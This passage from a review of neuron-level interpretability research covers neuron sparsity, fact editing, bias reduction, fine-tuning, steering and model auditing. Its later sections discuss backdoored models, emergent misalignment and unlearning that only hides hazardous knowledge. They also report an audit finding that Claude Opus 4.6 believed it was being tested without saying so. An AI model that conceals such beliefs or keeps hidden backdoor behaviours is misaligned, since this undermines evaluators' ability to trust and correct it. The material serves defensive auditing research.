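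In the third test, the agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of ten billion tokens did. An agent would be unlikely to manage this with a description that missed what drives the neuron. But a description could pass this test and still leave out other texts on which the neuron fires, as with the rare tornado mode.

The team also tested how much the model needs its weaker activations. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. Prediction error rose by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. But Bushnaq's argument about SAEs applies here too. When a model is already good, a small rise in error can correspond to a large loss of training compute. Still, the model kept most of its ability to predict text without the weak activations, which descriptions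 cover least well.

### Unrelated inputs but a single output

A neuron can fire on unrelated texts and still have the same effect on the output each time, as the "John" neuron does. Shone and Dunlap studied these effects by reading neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which takes later layers into account. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

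They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron would do this if its output vector promoted both "cat" and "tax", because any positive activation would then promote both words, even if only one suited the text. The result still allows for neurons that have a different meaning for each sign of activation. For example, a neuron could promote "cat" when its activation is positive and "tax" when it is negative, and it would never add both at once.

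The 1% figure depends on what the lens can detect. The lens may miss a second concept that no single token expresses, and its readings can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to token positions whose gradients corrupt the average, and built an improved version of the lens that mostly discards them.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which addresses the objection that meanings change from layer to layer. This makes it easier to compare neurons from different layers and to group those that promote the same concept. If each layer used its own coordinates, the same output vector would mean different things in different layers, and researchers would have to interpret each layer separately.

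This seems to conflict with Geva and colleagues' suggestion that early layers don't use the same coordinates as the output matrix. But the claim covers only "most layers", and both vocabulary projection and the Jacobian lens work worst in the first layers. A direction can also keep its meaning from one layer to the next while later neurons use it to compute something else.

### Larger models need more neurons

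inneratom-ai questioned whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found in one model means that language models in general are "clean". Its test of 23 models, which allowed the same 2.9% rise in prediction error, covered 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts models. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
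|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The total number of neurons in Gemma 3 grows 36-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the share needed to explain a prediction falls by less than half. Explaining a prediction therefore involves far more neurons in the largest model than in the smallest.

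These results are consistent with the claim that most individual neurons are readable, since a model could use 286,000 neurons per token and each could have a clear meaning. The counts cover all the neurons needed to predict ordinary text nearly as well as the unmodified model. Explaining one choice can take far fewer neurons, such as the roughly 200 in circuits for subject-verb agreement. But the results are evidence against the idea that larger models will be easier to explain in full because they are sparser.

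inneratom-ai also recalculated the figures for Goodfire's model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. They kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but if one counts the shared expert, their rule keeps about 18% of all active neurons. A shared expert with 512 neurons would produce this figure, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18%. The 12% mentioned earlier comes from ranking all the neurons together, which is more efficient. The difference matters for the headline number, but the model is still sparse by either measure.

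Another criticism is that an expert's neurons may look specialised because the router has already sorted the text, sending each expert only some of the tokens. In two models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups made by a standard clustering method. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their apparent clarity came from the sorting. Neither was the model that Goodfire tested, in which the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Cammarata's 90% estimate is also for a dense model, Qwen3-32B, so routing can't explain it. inneratom-ai plans to test that estimate separately.

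### Which texts the neurons face

The choice of text could also affect how clean neurons look. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that an explanation is most useful if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, since that is where unexpected and harmful behaviour is most likely to go unnoticed. A description that works on ordinary web pages may fail on such texts. The post suggests testing neurons on several kinds of unusual input:

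- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process
- random words and nonsense
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in later training
- attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it gives more information about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does. It reports no experiments, but its argument is worth taking seriously because the patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT changed with the source of the text. The agents wrote new texts that strongly activate neurons, which partly answers the argument by showing that the descriptions work beyond the original corpus. However, the agents wrote those texts to fit the descriptions, while the proposed tests would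 look for cases where the descriptions fail.

### Readable neurons and complex behaviour

Other critics doubt that readable neurons bring researchers much closer to understanding what models do. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions to Cammarata's essay that appeared in an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

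Hilton's percentage is hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model someone understands, but the results on circuits are consistent with it. In tests by Shilov and colleagues, small groups of neurons within a single layer could explain only about a tenth of predictions. Someone who knew what every neuron responds to would still have to work out how thousands of them combine over a long answer.

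Cammarata accepts part of this criticism. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He and his colleagues argue that readable neurons let researchers start studying those combinations without first training an SAE. Shone and Dunlap make a more practical case. They report that neurons can already help detect and steer some behaviours, even without a complete explanation of how the model produces them.

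## Does neuron attribution help to edit, detect or audit what a model does?

If attribution finds the parts of a model that matter, it should help people change the model or check it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift at Google DeepMind towards testing interpretability by this kind of practical use. The company's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and began working directly on safety problems.

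An intervention can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Suppose someone doubles the activations of ten neurons that supposedly represent danger, and the model refuses more requests for dangerous advice. The neurons might represent danger, or they might only promote the word "sorry", in which case the model would refuse more harmless requests too. Doubling the activations of ten random neurons would show whether the choice of neurons matters. To show that the neurons represent danger, one would also have to check that they affect the model's answers in other ways consistent with that meaning.

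### Choosing where to edit a fact

Meng and colleagues used causal traces, averaged over many facts, to decide where ROME should write a new fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether a fact's own trace predicts the best layer for editing it. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completed correctly. Editors usually change layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but the traces placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

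For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored the feedforward outputs around a given layer:

tracing effect = (p with noise and restoration − p with noise) / (p without noise − p with noise)

In their Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring the outputs around one layer raised it to 0.46, the tracing effect there would be about 0.5. They then used ROME to write a false answer into each of nine layers in turn, and scored each edit by

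rewrite score = (p of false answer after − p before) / (1 − p before)

A rewrite score of 1 means the edited model is certain of the false answer. Finally, they used regression to see how well they could predict this score.

| Information used for the prediction | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, tracing an individual fact adds almost nothing to predictions of how well the edit will work. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly less well on facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer.

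These figures may understate how useful the traces are, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for the traces to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the gap between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues also ran tests with more variation. They added three editing methods: one that spreads ROME's edit over several layers, one that fine-tunes a single layer, and one that fine-tunes five. They also added four goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in a right answer. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

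The traces were most useful for making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a goal that closely resembles tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for a localization method that zeroes representations instead of restoring them.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this would be surprising, since where information enters the stream should matter, given that swapping a model's layers badly damages it. Later work by Hochman and colleagues fits their suggestion, because a second set of layers could often lead the model to the same answer.

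If an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact is. Hase and colleagues list Dai and colleagues' paper on knowledge neurons among those that use interventions to confirm a location. Such a test is more informative if the same change fails elsewhere. However, Hase and colleagues edited whole feedforward matrices and didn't test integrated gradients, so their results don't show that attribution scores are useless for choosing neurons. They also credit causal tracing with pointing editors to the subject's last token.

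### Strengthening neurons to reduce bias

For facts, editing a few neurons has been much less reliable than ROME, both in Meng and colleagues' comparison and in the tests that Niu and colleagues cite. A likely reason is that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, as Shone and Dunlap found. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares neuron-level changes with other methods, but for social bias rather than facts.

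Pan and colleagues note that a model can recognise a stereotype as biased and still produce it. Their method, KnowBias, looks for neurons involved in recognising bias and amplifies them. They asked models yes-or-no questions such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?", expecting the answer "No". They scored neurons by their effect on the expected answer, using Dai and colleagues' version of integrated gradients, and kept those that scored highly on enough questions. They then multiplied these neurons' activations by a constant whenever the model ran. Neurons chosen with 45 questions reduced bias almost as well as neurons chosen with 225.

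KnowBias was compared with seven other methods on three bias benchmarks. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the average score on four tests of reasoning and general knowledge, on which the unmodified model averaged 66.6%. For methods with separate versions for gender, race and religion, the figure is the average of the three.

| Method | What it does | Average rank for reducing bias (1 is best, 8 is worst) | Accuracy on other tests |
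|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBias | Amplifies attributed neurons | 2.3 | 63.7% |
| ReGiFT | Fine-tunes on examples of reasoning | 3.9 | 59.0% |
| PEFT | Fine-tunes a small share of the parameters | 3.9 | 51.2% |
| Self-debiasing | Prompts the model | 4.0 | 55.0% |
| BiasEdit | Edits weights | 4.2 | 56.5% |
| CRISPR | Zeroes neurons linked to biased answers | 5.6 | 62.2% |
| LFTF | Locates bias in the model, then fine-tunes there | 5.8 | 66.5% |
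| FairSteer | Steers activations | 6.4 | 66.9% |

KnowBias also ranked first on the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. CRISPR, which removes neurons rather than amplifying them as KnowBias does, ranked well below it on all three models. LFTF and FairSteer did not lower scores on the other tests but were among the least effective at reducing bias. Of the eight methods, KnowBias struck the best balance between reducing bias and preserving scores on the other tests.

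The ranks show little about how much bias each method removed. On questions about gender that don't contain enough information for an answer, Llama 3.1 8B's bias score was already within 0.03 of the ideal of zero, and KnowBias reduced this distance to 0.003. On questions that do contain the answer, KnowBias reduced the distance from 0.91 to 0.71, so most of the measured bias remained.

KnowBias's side effects are also larger than they appear in Pan and colleagues' table. The table marks accuracy drops of at least 5% relative to the unmodified model, and KnowBias has none, but four of its 12 results show drops between 4.8% and 5%. All four tests are multiple choice. Harabor, Ye and colleagues found in *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 study of steering, that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers.

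Pan and colleagues found that KnowBias did substantially better than amplifying the same number of random neurons, so the choice of neurons matters. They also found that neurons chosen with questions about one kind of bias helped with others. On the StereoSet benchmark, where 1 is the best possible score, amplifying the neurons for race raised Llama 3.2 3B's gender score from 0.70 to 0.86, slightly more than amplifying those for gender did. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode general knowledge of bias.

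The paper's own examples raise doubts about this conclusion. In one, the unmodified model gave a probability of 84% to a man taking food to a homeless shelter and 11% to him looking for a car to steal. After amplification, each had a probability of about 50%. This is ideal by StereoSet's scoring, which gives the best score to a model that chooses stereotypes half the time. But if amplifying the neurons made the model apply its knowledge that a stereotype is unfair, it should not have made the stereotype more than four times as likely.

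The neurons may instead even out the probabilities of the plausible options. The probability of a third, irrelevant option about a marble fell from 4.4% to 0.7%, whereas it would have risen if the neurons just made the model less certain in general. One example isn't enough to show what the neurons do, but it does show that the benchmark score can improve for reasons unrelated to knowledge of bias. A better test would be whether the amplified model becomes more likely to object to stereotypes in its own words.

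### Training only selected neurons

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning*, try to limit this by updating only the weights of selected neurons. For each neuron, they record the activation at the last token of every training example and calculate

variation = (standard deviation of the activation) / (average activation)

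They keep neurons that are active and have low variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average activation. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a variation of 0.1 and would pass a cut-off of 0.5, but if its standard deviation were 3, its variation would be 1.5 and it would not pass.

This isn't attribution in the usual sense, because it ignores what a neuron does to the output. Neuron C in the toy layer would pass if it stayed near 3.0 on all text, even though it contributes nothing to the choice between cities. Wu and colleagues argue that steady activation marks the neurons most important to a task, but it could equally mark neurons that are active on almost any text.

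The method also involves selecting which examples to train on and, late in training, pulling the activations towards the average pattern they had before training. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on the full set of school mathematics problems. The middle row shows a rival method that selects neurons by gradient attribution.

| Training method | Score on mathematics | Average score on general tests |
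|---|---|---|
| Updating all weights | 84.9 | 58.1 |
| Updating neurons selected by gradient attribution | 85.8 | 67.2 |
| Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning | 87.6 | 67.1 |

With full training data, Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning beat updating all weights by an average of 2.1 to 2.8 points on each of three models, across mathematics, biomedical questions and dialogue summarisation. Both ways of selecting neurons prevented about the same amount of forgetting, which suggests that the benefit comes largely from changing fewer weights, whichever neurons they belong to. The 1.9-point gain over the rival approach could come from the choice of neurons or from the extra term in the training objective.

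Comparing the selected neurons with random ones would help separate these explanations, and Wu and colleagues include random selection among their baselines. They also report that each part of the method is effective when used alone. But even if the selected neurons train better than random ones, they may not have held any knowledge of mathematics beforehand. They may just be easy to train, or be in layers where changes have a large effect, as Hase and colleagues found for editing facts.

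### Detecting harmful text

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on open-weight models. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and readings from the Jacobian lens. Most attribution methods instead select neurons by their contribution to one particular answer.

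These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons needed no labels, so they could be useful for detecting a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet.

Using a neuron as a detector tests its interpretation fairly directly. Someone who picks a neuron because it seems to represent weapons can check whether it activates on new texts about weapons. If no labelled examples are used to correct a poor choice, a badly wrong interpretation should produce a poor detector. But a neuron may respond to a topic rather than to harm. A neuron for poisons could activate on both a plan to poison someone and advice on storing cleaning products safely, and it would still look like a good detector of harmful text if the harmless test texts rarely mentioned poison.

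Detection also doesn't show that the model relies on the neuron, which researchers have to intervene to test. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired most of the repairable damage from ablation, which is evidence that the description is accurate and that the neuron matters to the model.

### Steering with output vectors

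To steer a model with a neuron, one can add the neuron's output vector to the residual stream at a chosen strength. Shone and Dunlap found that this worked about as well as methods that need extra data and computation for training.

Matching trained steering methods is a modest standard, though. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called AxBench to compare many ways of controlling what a model writes. On two Gemma 2 models, prompting beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second. Someone who just wants a model to write about a topic may therefore do better by asking it to. Steering is more useful when prompting fails, or when the aim is to learn what a neuron does.

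Steering mainly tests a neuron's output vector. Adding that vector may make a model more polite even if the neuron rarely fires on conversations or usually has a negative activation. To learn what the neuron does, one would also have to record its ordinary activations and test whether removing it makes the model less polite.

Harabor and colleagues showed why steering tests need random controls. They tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger) in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. They built one steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in a method for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, so a signal that helps detect a behaviour need not help control it. They tested directions in the model's activations, not individual neurons,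 but the same problem could arise with a neuron that fires alongside a behaviour without causing it.

### Finding behaviours added by fine-tuning

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit models for behaviours that fine-tuning had added. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This is possible because fine-tuning mostly reuses what neurons already do. A neuron that promotes insults before fine-tuning will probably still promote them afterwards, so its earlier interpretation can help explain a change in its weights.

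They tested this on models that researchers had deliberately given known problems:

- **backdoors**, which produce a behaviour only when a trigger is present
- **emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely
- **subliminal learning**, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems to have nothing to do with it

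The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also developed methods that find them from the weights. This is especially useful for backdoors, because an auditor who only talks to the model may never use the trigger. When Harabor and colleagues used steering, a direction built from the trigger worked better than their other one, but someone who downloads a model wouldn't know the trigger.

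An auditor can compare two versions of a model only if they have the original. The comparison also can't reveal a problem that existed before fine-tuning, since both versions would share it. A model with one deliberately added behaviour is probably easier to audit than one trained for many purposes at once, because most of the changed neurons in the second model would be unrelated to the problem.

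Auditors can also use trained tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents with this tool did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to its training data. Anthropic also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Unlike a single neuron, the tool can describe a whole activation in sentences, but it requires training two more copies of the model.

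A neuron's interpretation doesn't have to be exactly right to help an auditor. A vague label such as "insults" can still suggest what to ask the model, and the replies then show whether the problem exists. Finding the behaviour shows that the neurons were useful leads. To show that particular neurons cause it, the auditor needs a further test, such as restoring the neurons' original weights and checking whether the behaviour disappears while the model's other abilities remain.

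### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge while keeping the rest of what it knows. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained this way to forget cybersecurity material. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and comparing neurons before and after unlearning helped show how the knowledge was hidden.

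A low score on a subject the model was trained to forget can't show whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed. Suppose a model has learned that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and further training makes one neuron subtract 6 from Dublin's logit whenever a question mentions Ireland. The model now gets the capital wrong, as if it had forgotten it. But the neurons that link Ireland to Dublin are unchanged, and the answer could return if that one neuron stopped firing.

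This matters most for models whose weights are public, since their developers can't control what people do with them after release. A developer who relied on the test score might release a model believing it no longer contained the hazardous knowledge.

The finding depends more on interpreting neurons correctly than steering does. A steering vector is useful if it changes the output as intended, whatever it represents. But a model could lose specific facts about computer security while its neurons that respond to the topic stay unchanged. Showing that the facts survive requires evidence that the model can still use them, as well as neurons that appear to represent them.
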